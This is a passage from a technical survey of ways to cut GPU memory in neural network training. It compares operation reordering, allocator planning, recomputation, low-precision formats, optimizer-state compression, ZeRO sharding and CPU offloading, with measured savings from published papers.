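The integer program is also large. It has two unknowns for every combination of tensor and operation, so a network with 2,000 of each would have eight million, not counting the addresses. Steiner and colleagues shrink the program by calculating the earliest and latest step at which each operation could run, which fixes the values of its unknowns outside that range. They also leave out the address conditions for pairs of tensors that can never be in memory together.

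### What MODeL saved

Steiner and colleagues tested MODeL on ten networks published between 2012 and 2020, using PyTorch 1.11 and one A100. Most were image or video networks. The largest was the language model BERT, with 2,116 operations. They trained each network at batch sizes of 1 and 32.

| Average result | Batch size 1 | Batch size 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Total reduction in peak memory | 31.4% | 32.8% |
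| Fragmentation with PyTorch, all of which MODeL removed | 7.8% | 21.3% |
| Reduction from reordering alone | 23.9% | 11.7% |

The total saving for individual networks ranged from 8 to 45 percent at batch size 1 and from 12 to 68 percent at batch size 32. Planning took 7.4 seconds on average and 18.1 seconds at most. It needs to happen only once per run.

To combine the two savings, multiply the fractions of memory that remain. At batch size 32, removing fragmentation through better placement leaves 78.7 percent of the memory, and reordering leaves 88.3 percent of that, or about 69.5 percent of the original. The implied saving of 30.5 percent is close to the measured 32.8 percent. The two figures can differ because an average of products is not the same as a product of averages. The total saving is similar at both batch sizes, but most of it comes from reordering at batch size 1 and from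 better placement at batch size 32.

Reordering helps less with large batches because it can do little to reduce the memory used by activations, which the backward pass still needs. It can reduce gradient memory more, since the software can choose when to calculate each gradient and apply it to the weights. Activations grow with the batch, but weight gradients stay the same size. Suppose peak memory consists of 2 GB of activations and 1 GB of gradients. Reordering that removes the gradients from the peak would cut it by a third. With a batch 32 times as large, activations take 64 GB, and removing the same 1 GB would cut the peak by only 1.5 percent.

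Steiner and colleagues name three limits of their method. It only works on networks that can be represented as a graph of operations and tensors, which they consider a minor restriction. The sizes of all tensors must be known in advance, so the software has to plan for the longest text when lengths vary. The method also assumes one continuous memory space. They say it could be extended to several devices, but they didn't do this.

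### Planning for larger networks

*ROAM* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program meant to make this kind of planning work for larger networks. The program looks for operations whose place in the order is fixed, cuts the graph there, solves a small integer program for each piece and joins the results. It also decides when to update each weight. Updating early lets the software free the gradient sooner, but Adam needs temporary memory about three times the gradient's size, so an update when memory is nearly full can raise the peak.

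On seven networks, again with batches of 1 and 32, ROAM used on average 35.7 percent less memory than PyTorch and 13.3 percent less than two simple rules used together. One rule picks the next operation by how little memory it adds, and the other places the longest-lived tensors first. These averages imply that the simple rules alone would save roughly 26 percent compared with PyTorch, so most of the benefit doesn't require an elaborate solver.

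ROAM also used 27.2 percent less memory than MODeL, but this comparison reflects planning time more than the best achievable layout. Shu and colleagues gave MODeL an hour per network, and for BERT it left more than two-thirds of the memory fragmented. When they required it to run one operation at a time, it finished only AlexNet at batch size 1. These results are hard to reconcile with the 18 seconds that MODeL's developers reported as their worst case. The training optimizer may explain part of the difference. Shu and colleagues used Adam, which adds many operations that can run at almost any time after the gradients exist, while the usage example published with MODeL has a much simpler optimizer.

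PyTorch also had more fragmentation on the networks in these tests than it would on a typical language model. In Shu and colleagues' measurements, three small image networks had fragmentation of 53 to 80 percent at batch size 1. The two transformers, BERT and an image model called ViT, averaged about 9 percent across both batch sizes.

Shu and colleagues' largest test was GPT2-XL, a language model whose training graph has more than 10,000 operations. ROAM could plan it, but MODeL failed on an optimization problem with over 22 million unknowns. PyTorch's own operation order was better than the one from the simple rules, and the room for improvement shrank as the batch grew from one to four. They argue that planning is still useful because large models often have to run with small microbatches on each GPU.

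### Reordering in current software

PyTorch's compiler already tries to reorder operations to save memory. In *Peak-Memory Schedules You Can Trust*, Fomin, Koryabkin and Sheludko (2026) measured how much more memory a better order could save. They trained networks on a CPU, where they could predict memory use to the byte. For 15 transformers not used to design the method, the median saving was 1.3 percent and the highest was 2.75 percent. The highest saving in any training test was 7.6 percent.

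In one small transformer, changing when gradients were created could still save memory. PyTorch's order created two gradients, of 64 and 16 kibibytes, just before the most memory-intensive part of the backward pass. The new order created them afterwards but had to keep a 32-kibibyte activation a little longer, for a net saving of 48 kibibytes.

Fomin and colleagues also calculated lower limits on peak memory. An order that reaches the limit is optimal, and this proved their orders optimal for 115 of 122 graphs, usually in a few thousandths of a second. Most real networks are easy cases, though the general problem may be hard, because they leave little freedom in how operations can be ordered. The proofs covered the forward passes of GPT-2 and Llama when reading text without training. The only network that improved in these forward-pass tests was DeepLabV3, an image model with five parallel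 branches, which used 10 percent less memory.

These savings are much smaller than the 12 to 24 percent that MODeL saved by reordering. A likely reason is that Fomin and colleagues' tests had no optimizer step, so all the gradients had to stay in memory until the backward pass ended. MODeL also planned the weight updates, so it could apply a gradient and free it during the backward pass. PyTorch's built-in reordering doesn't explain the difference, because when Fomin and colleagues turned it off, peak memory rose in only two of eight configurations, by less than 2 percent.

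A theoretical saving may also disappear on a GPU, because the size of the block PyTorch gives a tensor depends on earlier requests. The new order lowered the allocated peak in 25 of 50 GPU configurations and raised it in 8. Fomin and colleagues therefore recommend measuring one step and keeping the original order unless the new one is better. With that precaution, the average saving was 0.92 percent.

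### Fragmentation in large language models

In large language models, choosing where to store tensors can save more memory than reordering operations. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Reducing GPU Memory Fragmentation via Spatio-Temporal Planning for Efficient Large-Scale Model Training* that PyTorch wasted up to 43 percent of the memory it reserved. Other memory-saving techniques can increase this waste. In a test with a small version of GPT-2, tensors filled about 90 percent of reserved memory in an ordinary run, but only about 60 percent with recomputation, which creates and frees many more short-lived tensors.

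The team's allocator, STWeaver, takes advantage of the regularity of these models. One training step of Llama2-7B creates more than 50,000 tensors larger than 512 bytes, but they come in only about 32 sizes because the layers are nearly identical. The tensors' lifetimes are regular too, because every microbatch follows the same pattern.

STWeaver records one training step and groups tensors that are allocated and freed in the same phases. It packs each group into a block, reuses the same address for blocks of the same size at different times, and places the largest blocks first so smaller ones can fill the gaps. This doesn't guarantee the best layout, but it produces a plan within minutes.

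Tensor sizes are harder to predict in mixture-of-experts models because the number of tokens sent to each expert changes from step to step. STWeaver can still predict the layers in which these tensors will be created and freed. It marks the memory that the plan leaves empty during that time, then chooses exact addresses there during the run. If a tensor doesn't fit, STWeaver uses an ordinary allocator.

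Huang and colleagues compared STWeaver with PyTorch's default allocator and two alternatives that use virtual memory, which lets a program use scattered physical memory as one continuous range of addresses. PyTorch's expandable segments use it to grow blocks, and a separate program called GMLake uses it to join scattered free blocks into one.

| Allocator | Share of reserved memory in use, dense models | Average fragmentation, mixture-of-experts model |
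|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | 57.2–93.8% | 17.7% |
| GMLake | 53.6–96.5% | 20.3% |
| PyTorch expandable segments | 62.4–94.9% | 6.9% |
| STWeaver | over 95% | 4.3% |

STWeaver reduced fragmentation by an average of 79.2 percent, but the saving in total memory is smaller. For the mixture-of-experts model, cutting fragmentation from 17.7 to 4.3 percent reduces reserved memory by about 14 percent. Compared with expandable segments, the saving is just under 3 percent. A developer already using expandable segments therefore has much less to gain on such a model, though on dense models that option can still waste more than a third of the memory in a bad case.

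Virtual memory can also slow training. GMLake reached nearly 98 percent efficiency on the mixture-of-experts model by joining smaller blocks, but it slowed training by 56 percent. STWeaver had almost no effect on speed.

Even a modest memory saving can speed up training if it lets a faster configuration fit. On 16 H200s, the team's preferred configuration for training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-14B ran out of memory with PyTorch's allocator but fit in memory with STWeaver. Without STWeaver, the team could make the run fit by using recomputation, which was 24.5 percent slower, or by splitting each layer over four accelerators instead of two, which was 7.1 percent slower.

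### How far the 30 percent carries over

MODeL's average memory saving of about 30 percent shouldn't be applied to a large language model trained on many accelerators. Much of that saving came from reordering operations, and few of the operations in these models can be reordered. Each layer needs the result of the previous one, and Steiner and colleagues note that a simple chain of operations has only one possible order. A transformer allows some reordering within each layer and in the timing of its gradients. But large runs often add up gradients over several microbatches, so the gradients have to stay in memory and reordering can't free them early.

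Reordering also affects only part of the memory. Fomin and colleagues' percentages leave out the weights, and their tests had no optimizer values. In the previous section's example of a 70-billion-parameter model, activations and gradients make up at most 231 GB of the 1,211 GB total. Saving 3 percent of that would free about 7 GB, or 0.6 percent of the total. Larger microbatches would raise the percentage of total memory saved, but not above 3 percent.

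The saving from better placement carries over more fully to large runs, because fragmentation does waste memory in them. The size of the saving depends on the allocator already in use. Judging by Huang and colleagues' figures, it could be anywhere from about 1 percent, for a run that PyTorch already handles well, to about 40 percent in the worst case. They tested models with up to 72 billion parameters on clusters of up to 128 GPUs. Their tests are much closer to a large training run than MODeL's, though the clusters were still far smaller than the largest ones.

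When training uses many accelerators, each has its own memory and can follow its own plan, but only savings on the fullest accelerator help the run fit. Once the software has found the order of operations with the lowest peak memory use, planning can't reduce the memory that tensors need at that peak any further. If tensors already fill 95 percent of an accelerator's reserved memory at the peak, better placement can recover at most the other 5 percent.

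## Saving memory with extra arithmetic or lower precision

To reduce peak memory further than planning can, software has to keep fewer tensors or store each one in fewer bytes. Recomputation discards activations during the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. This takes extra time but gives the same model. Lower precision stores numbers in fewer bits and usually speeds up training, but the extra rounding can make the model worse.

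### The square-root scheme

*Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2016) adapted recomputation from older work on calculating derivatives by computer. Suppose a network has 100 layers whose activations are all the same size. Ordinary training keeps all 100 sets of activations until the backward pass. The paper's method divides the network into 10 blocks of 10 layers and keeps only one set of activations per block, called a checkpoint.

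The backward pass starts with the last block. The software runs that block forward again from its checkpoint, this time keeping the activations of all 10 layers. It calculates the gradients, frees the activations and moves to the previous block. The software never stores more than 10 checkpoints and 10 layers' activations at once, so the run needs space for about 20 layers instead of 100.

If *n* layers are split into *k* blocks, the memory needed is *k* + *n*/*k*, measured in layer outputs. Fewer blocks mean fewer checkpoints but more layers to rebuild at once. The sum is smallest when its derivative, 1 − *n*/*k*², is zero, which gives *k* = √*n* and a total of 2√*n*. With 100 layers, 10 blocks need space for 20 outputs, while either 4 or 25 blocks would need space for 29.

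The scheme adds one forward pass to each training step. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this increased the running time by about 30 percent, and the memory for a 1,000-layer image network fell from 48 GB to 7 GB. Applying the scheme again inside each block can reduce the memory for an *n*-layer network to that of about log₂ *n* layers, or 7 layers for a 100-layer network. But this version repeats the forward pass several times, and Chen and colleagues didn't expect it to be common.

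A transformer layer's input takes 2*sbh* bytes, compared with 34*sbh* for everything the layer saves when attention scores aren't stored. Software can save memory by keeping only each layer's input and recomputing the other activations one layer at a time, a method called full recomputation. For the 70-billion-parameter model with one sequence of 4,096 tokens, the inputs take 5.4 GB and the activations of the layer being recomputed take 1.1 GB. This reduces activation memory from 91 GB to about 6.5 GB.

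Recomputation reduces the minimum number of 80 GB accelerators only from 16 to 15, because the model state still takes 1,120 GB. It saves more when the microbatch is larger. With four sequences per microbatch, it would reduce the activations from 365 GB to 26 GB, and the minimum from 19 accelerators to 15.

### Operations required and operations executed

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens requires about 6*ND* operations. Full recomputation adds a second forward pass, which takes another 2*ND*:

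6*ND* + 2*ND* = 8*ND*

With full recomputation, the hardware executes one third more operations, but the model has the same number of parameters and learns from the same tokens. The earlier example of 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens requires 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the hardware executes about 8.4 × 10^24. A thousand accelerators that each sustain 400 trillion FLOP/s would need 243 days instead of 182.

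Engineers use two measures of how well a run uses its chips. Model FLOPs utilization divides the operations the model requires per second by the chips' peak rate. Hardware FLOPs utilization divides all the operations the chips execute per second, including repeated ones, by the same peak rate.

The difference can mislead an inspector. Korthikanti and colleagues trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s and reached a model FLOPs utilization of 42.1 percent with full recomputation. Eliminating most of the recomputation raised it to 54.2 percent. Hardware utilization would have been about 56 percent in the first run and 55 percent in the second. A monitor that counted executed operations would have recorded nearly the same rate for both, although the second run trained the model 29 percent faster.

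Anyone who estimates training compute from the number of chips, the time and the utilization therefore needs to know whether the utilization figure includes recomputation. The hardware figure does, so for a run with full recomputation it gives an estimate a third above 6*ND*. Whether a legal threshold counts the repeated operations depends on the rule's definitions.

### Recalculating only some activations

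Some activations, most clearly attention scores, take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to recalculate. For MT-NLG, a 530-billion-parameter language model, Korthikanti and colleagues calculated that discarding and recalculating them saves 65 percent of activation memory and adds 1.6 percent to the operations. On models of 530 billion and one trillion parameters, this selective recomputation slowed each layer by about 2 percent, compared with 36 percent for full recomputation. The timings also include the benefit of dividing some activations among accelerators.

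Runs that use FlashAttention already have most of this saving, but they can still discard other activations. For example, the feed-forward block stores both the input and the output of its non-linear function, at 8*sbh* bytes each. Software can discard the output and recalculate it from the input with very little arithmetic. That would reduce the remaining activations from 34*sbh* to 26*sbh*, or from 91 GB to 70 GB in the 70-billion-parameter example.

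A poor choice of what to discard can waste time or even increase memory use. In *Echo*, Zheng, Vijaykumar and Pekhimenko give the example *z* = tanh(*x* + *y*), where *x*, *y* and *z* are lists of the same length. The backward pass needs only *z*. If the software discards *z* to recalculate it later, it must keep *x* and *y*, which together take twice as much space, so memory use rises unless something else already needs *x* and *y*.

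Zheng and colleagues also tried Chen and colleagues' method on a translation model. The method reduced memory use from 10.0 GB to 7.4 GB, or 26 percent, but cut training speed by 17 percent. Zheng and colleagues' own compiler compares the memory that each recomputation would free with the memory it would take up. It reduced the same model's memory use by a factor of 3.13, and by an average factor of 1.89 over four models.

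*Checkmate* (Jain, Jain and colleagues, 2019) looks for the best possible choice of what to store and what to recompute. It uses an integer program like MODeL's, except that it can create a tensor more than once. For each stage of a training step, the unknowns represent which operations run and which results stay in memory. The solver minimises total computing time, based on operation times measured beforehand on the actual chip, while keeping memory use under a fixed limit.

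Checkmate's advantage is greatest on networks whose layers need very different amounts of computation. In VGG19, an image network, the most demanding layer takes about a million times as much computation as the least demanding, so a rule that treats layers alike works badly. Training U-Net, another image network, with a batch of 32 would normally need 23 GB, but Checkmate found a schedule that fits on a 16 GB accelerator with less than 10 percent overhead. For MobileNet, it calculated that the batch could be 5.1 times as large if the added computation were limited to one extra forward pass.

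Finding these schedules can take too long. Jain and colleagues found no workable solution for the network DenseNet161 within a day. Their faster method allows fractional answers and then rounds them, and in their tests it came within 6 percent of the optimum. But *Moccasin* (2023), which presents a competing method, reports that on many networks the rounded schedules were far from optimal or exceeded the memory limit. Large transformers probably gain less from an exact solver, because their layers are nearly identical and one good rule can work for all of them.

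Accounts of recent training runs describe such simple rules. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model trained mostly with 8-bit arithmetic, says that its developers recalculated only the feed-forward blocks and one expansion step in attention. These parts held most of the activation memory. In preliminary tests, full recomputation slowed training by several tens of percent. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) describes a 17-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model whose developers recalculated the expert layers.

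In a standard transformer, the feed-forward blocks account for two-thirds of the arithmetic in the weight matrices, so recalculating those blocks in full would raise the number of operations executed from 6*ND* to about 7.3*ND*. An inspector who knows only that a run used recomputation can therefore place the total between 6*ND* and 8*ND*, provided the software recalculates nothing more than once.

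### Numbers in 8 and 4 bits

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. In the common format, these are zero, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Most weights and gradients are far smaller than 0.5, so the software divides them into blocks and gives each block a scale factor.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.012. Dividing by a scale factor of 0.002 turns it into 6. A weight of 0.0052 becomes 2.6, which rounds to 3 and so represents 0.006, an error of 15 percent. A weight of 0.0004 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero.

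Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators support two 4-bit formats of this kind, MXFP4 and NVFP4. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 numbers. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, so one scale factor is more likely to suit the whole block. NVFP4's scale factors are also more precise. Each one takes 8 bits, so NVFP4 needs 4.5 bits per number. MXFP8, a similar 8-bit format, has blocks of 32 and needs 8.25 bits per number.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by NVIDIA, describes four measures that limit the damage from rounding:

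- The software rounds gradients randomly, so that 2.6 becomes 3 in 60 percent of cases and 2 in the rest. The errors then average out over many steps.
- Before calculating weight gradients, it mixes groups of 16 values so that one very large value spreads over the group. Mixing both inputs in the same way leaves their product unchanged.
- It scales weights in square blocks, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights.
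- It keeps about 15 percent of the layers, mostly at the end of the network, in a more precise format.

A model trained "in 4 bits" therefore uses a mixture of number formats. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 120-billion-parameter model, lists 16-bit formats for the embeddings, the matrices in the attention layers and the last 15 percent of the network. One other type of matrix uses 8 bits, because too many of its values became zero in 4 bits.

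Developers use these formats largely for speed. Blackwell accelerators can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and 4-bit numbers four to six times as fast as 16-bit numbers, depending on the accelerator version. A whole training run speeds up much less because it includes other work. For A.X K1, 8-bit arithmetic raised training speed by only about 10 percent.

### Bytes per parameter

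Using fewer bits in the multiplications saves little of the memory that holds model state. The NVFP4 recipe keeps the master weights, the weight gradients and both of Adam's averages as 32-bit numbers, which take 16 bytes per parameter. Only the copy of the weights used in the multiplications shrinks, from 2 bytes per parameter to 0.56. A 16-bit run that also kept its gradients in 32 bits would need 18 bytes per parameter, so the saving is about 8 percent.

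Larger savings come from the optimizer. Storing Adam's two averages in 8 bits each would take about 2 bytes per parameter instead of 8. Other optimizers keep only one average or, like Adafactor, summarise the average of squares with one number for each row and column of a weight matrix.

Low-rank methods compress the gradient before the optimizer uses it. Schmidt and colleagues name GaLore as an example. For a square weight matrix with 8,192 rows, such a method could project the gradient onto 1,024 directions and keep Adam's averages only for those. The averages would then take 1 byte per parameter instead of 8, and the projection matrix would add 0.5 bytes per parameter.

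The following counts apply these choices to a model with 70 billion parameters, assuming the software keeps one copy of each item and uses the stated format in every layer.

| Method | Weights for arithmetic | Gradients | Optimizer averages | Master weights | Total bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit training with Adam | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 1,120 GB |
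| 8-bit training as for A.X K1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 910 GB |
| 4-bit training with the NVFP4 recipe | 0.56 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16.6 | 1,159 GB |
| 16-bit training, 8-bit Adam averages | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 700 GB |
| 16-bit training, one 32-bit average | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 840 GB |
| 16-bit training, low-rank averages | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 9.5 | 665 GB |

The 4-bit run needs more memory for model state than the ordinary 16-bit run because its gradients take 4 bytes instead of 2. A.X K1 saves memory mainly by storing Adam's averages in 16 bits.

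Fine-tuning allows a much larger reduction. LoRA, which Schmidt and colleagues call one of the most influential methods, freezes the original weights and trains two narrow matrices beside each weight matrix. If each narrow matrix had 16 columns or rows, roughly 0.4 percent of the parameters would be trainable. Model state for the 70-billion-parameter model would fall to about 144 GB, nearly all of it frozen 16-bit weights. The survey warns that training so few parameters may limit what the model can learn.

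Lower precision also shrinks activations. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes a widely used training library, notes that activations often take more memory than all the model state in large mixture-of-experts runs. It lists lower precision ahead of recomputation and offloading because lower precision has less overhead.

Of the 34*sbh* bytes that a standard transformer layer stores, 14*sbh* are inputs to weight matrices. Storing only these inputs in 8 bits would cut activation memory by about 21 percent, and storing them in 4 bits would cut it by about 30 percent. For the 70-billion-parameter example, 91 GB would fall to about 72 GB or 64 GB. Attention and normalisation usually stay in 16 bits, so halving the bits used in weight multiplications doesn't halve activation memory.

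### Results from 8-bit and 4-bit pretraining

Developers measure how much rounding harms training by comparing the run's loss with that of a more precise run. For 8-bit training, the gap can be very small. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) reports that a mixture-of-experts model trained this way had a final loss within 0.1 percent of the loss from 16-bit training.

The gap is usually larger at 4-bit precision. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined several published methods and compared the result with full 16-bit runs. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares ten 4-bit variants in a shorter test. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), another NVIDIA report, covers the largest model.

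| Source | Format | Parameters | Tokens | Loss gap | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* | MXFP8 | 16 billion, 2.5 billion active | 1 trillion | within 0.1% | 16-bit run |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | slightly above 1.5% | 8-bit run |
| Agrusa and colleagues | NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% | 16-bit run |
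| Agrusa and colleagues | NVFP4 | 32 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | under 0.81% | 16-bit run |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | NVFP4, MXFP4 and mixtures | 8 billion | 160 billion | 0.87–6.53% | 16-bit run |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | NVFP4 | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | under 0.4% on average | short 16-bit continuations |

The gap for the 12-billion-parameter model stayed below 1 percent for most of the run and widened near the end, when the developers reduced the size of the weight updates. Switching to 16 bits for this last phase narrows the gap. In Format-Aware Fusion's eight-billion-parameter test, keeping the last four blocks of layers in 16 bits gave the best result. Those percentages come from the loss on a single batch, so small differences between variants mean little.

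Larger models may suffer less from lower precision. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap below 1 percent for a model with 3 billion active parameters and below 0.6 percent for one with 8 billion. Nemotron 3 Ultra's figure seems to continue this trend, but NVIDIA measured it differently. It took copies of the partly trained model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to 16 bits and trained each for another 74 billion tokens.

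The comparison shows how much loss 16-bit training can recover in that time. It may miss lasting differences from a model trained in 16 bits from the start, although NVIDIA cites earlier tests in which switching recovered most of the gap. The gap from the third copy fell to 0.03 percent, but training was becoming unstable at that stage in both formats, so 4-bit arithmetic at that stage was probably not the only cause of the instability.

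### Why lower precision needs a quality check

Recomputation, like better planning, leaves the gradients mathematically the same, as long as the software repeats any random choices, such as dropout masks. Lower precision changes the gradients through rounding, and each update starts from weights that earlier rounding errors have altered.

Some errors build up instead of averaging out. During the training of Nemotron 3 Super, the number of weight gradients that were exactly zero rose to 7 percent of the number of parameters. NVIDIA trained a smaller model in both NVFP4 and 16 bits and found about three times as many zero gradients with NVFP4. The number returned to normal when the engineers switched back to 16 bits.

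Optimizers with compressed state carry similar risks. Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient. If 8-bit rounding turns a tiny average squared gradient into zero, the update can become far too large. A low-rank optimizer discards the parts of a gradient that lie outside its chosen directions. An optimizer that keeps only one average uses a different update rule from Adam's.

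Short tests can miss these problems. Agrusa and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in 4 bits, and its loss diverged after 300 billion tokens of normal training. Training remained stable when they kept the last 15 percent of the layers in 16 bits. The ranking of methods also didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first.

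Benchmark scores are too noisy to replace a comparison of losses. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained three times with the same method, the final training losses differed by only 0.027 percent, while scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, varied by nearly 10 percent. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58 on that test after 4-bit training and 62.62 after 8-bit training. The similar scores are reassuring but can't rule out a small loss of quality from 4-bit training.

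The best way to check whether lower precision made a model worse is to train the same model on the same data in 16 bits, then compare the two on text that was not in the training data. For a very large model, this would cost at least as much as the original run, so developers rely on tests with smaller models or short continuations of training. If the low-precision model is worse, a claim about what the hardware can train has to account for the difference.

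The savings below are relative to 16-bit training with Adam unless stated otherwise. The savings for weights and activations assume that both runs use the same gradient format.

| Technique | Memory saved | Extra operations | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | About 93% of activations in the 70-billion-parameter example | About 33% | None |
| Selective recomputation of attention scores | 65–70% of activations in MT-NLG and GPT-3; little if the run already uses FlashAttention | 1.6–2.7% | None |
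| Optimal recomputation schedule | Depends on the limit set; up to 5.1 times the batch size on MobileNet | At most one forward pass in that test | None |
| 8-bit weights and activations | About 1 byte per parameter and 21% of activations | Little, for scaling and rounding | Loss within 0.1% of 16-bit training in one test |
| 4-bit weights and activations | About 1.4 bytes per parameter and 30% of activations | Little, for scaling, mixing and rounding | Loss about 0.8–1.2% higher in the best trillion-token tests; can diverge |
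| 8-bit optimizer averages | About 6 bytes per parameter | Little, for conversion | Can change the model; needs a test |
| Optimizer with one average | 4 bytes per parameter | Depends on the optimizer | Different update rule; needs a test |
| Low-rank optimizer averages | About 6.5 bytes per parameter at one-eighth of full rank | Little with large batches, for projection | Loses part of each gradient; needs a test |

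## Moving model state to host memory and other accelerators

Sharding splits the model state across several accelerators, and offloading moves it to host memory or disk. Both keep all the data, unlike recomputation and lower precision, which reduce the amount a run keeps in memory. Sharding and offloading don't change the training method, so the model should come out the same apart from rounding, but they take extra time because the data has to travel to the chip that needs it.

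### Sharding in three stages

In ordinary data-parallel training, each accelerator holds the whole model state and processes its own part of the batch. The accelerators then average their gradients and all make the same update. ZeRO, the method that Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes the duplicates in three stages:

- Stage 1 splits the optimizer values, including the 32-bit master weights. Each accelerator updates only its own share of the weights and sends the new values to the others.
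- Stage 2 also splits the gradients. When the backward pass has produced a layer's gradients, the accelerators add them up on the one responsible for those weights, and the others free their copies.
- Stage 3 also splits the 16-bit weights. Just before a layer runs, the accelerators that hold its weights send them to the rest, which discard them after use.

The table below shows how much model state each accelerator holds at each stage, with *d* accelerators and 16 bytes of model state per parameter. The last column gives how many numbers each accelerator exchanges per training step, where *N* is the number of parameters.

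| | Bytes per parameter on each accelerator | 70 billion parameters, 64 accelerators | Numbers exchanged per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharding | 16 | 1,120 GB | 2*N* |
| Stage 1 | 4 + 12/*d* | 293 GB | 2*N* |
| Stage 2 | 2 + 14/*d* | 155 GB | 2*N* |
| Stage 3 | 16/*d* | 17.5 GB | 3*N* |

Only stage 3 makes this model fit on accelerators with 80 GB. Adding accelerators wouldn't help at stage 2, because each one would still hold all the 16-bit weights, which take 140 GB.

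Stages 1 and 2 need no extra communication. Without sharding, the accelerators average gradients in two operations, each of which moves about *N* numbers per accelerator. The first adds up the gradients so that each accelerator has the totals for its own share, and the second sends those totals to all the accelerators. Stages 1 and 2 keep the first operation, then send updated weights instead of gradient totals, which is the same amount of data.

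Stage 3 has to send the weights twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, and still has to add up the gradients. This raises traffic from 2*N* to 3*N*, a factor of 1.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number, traffic rises from 280 GB to 420 GB per accelerator per step. The factor of 1.5 assumes that the software processes the whole batch at once. With eight microbatches, it normally has to collect the weights 16 times instead of twice.

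Sharding can also speed up training. When Rajbhandari and colleagues trained a 60-billion-parameter model on 64 to 400 GPUs, doubling the number of GPUs more than doubled total throughput, because each GPU held less model state and had room for a larger batch. These tests used only the first two stages, combined with splitting individual layers across GPUs.

The three stages don't reduce the memory used by activations, since every accelerator still stores those for its own part of the batch. They also don't add computing speed. Rajbhandari and colleagues expected that training their trillion-parameter example on 1,024 GPUs of the time could take more than a year.

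### Offloading the optimizer

A sharded run still needs enough accelerators to hold one full copy of the model state. In *ZeRO-Offload*, Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2021) kept most of that state in host memory instead, and worked out which data and calculations should move to the server's CPU.

The arithmetic in the forward and backward passes grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, while the arithmetic in the weight update grows only with the number of parameters. Because a CPU is far slower than a GPU, Ren and colleagues ran only the update on the CPU.

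They then looked for the division that sends the least data over the link. If the 32-bit values stay with the processor that updates them and the 16-bit weights stay on the GPU, each step sends two bytes of gradient per parameter to that processor and two bytes of updated weight back. Separating the 32-bit values from the update, or the 16-bit weights from the forward and backward passes, would raise the total from four bytes per parameter to at least six. Storing the gradients in host memory adds no traffic, so they go there too.

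The GPU then holds 2 bytes of model state per parameter instead of 16. (The paper's table lists 4 bytes for this case, which doesn't match the eightfold reduction beside it.) On a V100 GPU with 32 GB, Ren and colleagues could train a model with 13 billion parameters, whose weights take 26 GB. Ordinary PyTorch ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters. The method stops working when the 16-bit weights alone no longer fit, as with 70 billion parameters on an 80 GB accelerator.

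The update takes the same time however few tokens the GPU has processed, so with a small batch the GPU may have to wait for the CPU. Ren and colleagues wrote a CPU version of Adam that ran up to six times as fast as PyTorch's. They also added an option that lets the GPU start the next step before the latest update is ready, which raised throughput by up to 1.5 times. This option changes the training method, because each gradient is computed from slightly outdated weights, but they found no loss of accuracy when the delay began after the first few dozen steps.

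Training larger models requires moving the weights off the GPU as well. Ren and colleagues compared ZeRO-Offload with L2L, which keeps one layer at a time on the GPU. L2L could train a 17-billion-parameter model on the same V100, but ZeRO-Offload was 14 percent faster on average on models that both could train. ZeRO-Infinity, a 2021 successor to ZeRO-Offload, can move all the model state between the GPU, host memory and disk. L2L and ZeRO-Infinity have to bring weights to the GPU repeatedly, which slows training whenever the GPU has to wait for them.

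### How MegaTrain runs a training step

MegaTrain, which Yuan and colleagues released in April 2026, keeps the whole model state in host memory and uses the GPU only for calculation. One training step works as follows:

1. Host memory holds each layer's weights, gradients and optimizer averages in one continuous block, so a layer's weights can cross the link in a single large transfer.
2. In the forward pass, the link delivers weights to two buffers on the GPU in turn. While the GPU calculates one layer from one buffer, the next layer's weights arrive in the other. This is called double buffering.
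3. The GPU frees each layer's weights after using them. It keeps activations only at intervals, for example every four layers.
4. The backward pass handles one block of layers at a time, starting with the last. The software loads the block's weights again to recompute the activations, then loads them once more in reverse order to calculate the gradients.
5. Each layer's gradients go back to host memory as soon as they are ready, while the GPU continues with other work.
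6. The ordinary processor adds up the gradients and runs Adam. The update needs little arithmetic but uses all the optimizer values, so sending those to the GPU and back would take longer than calculating on the processor.

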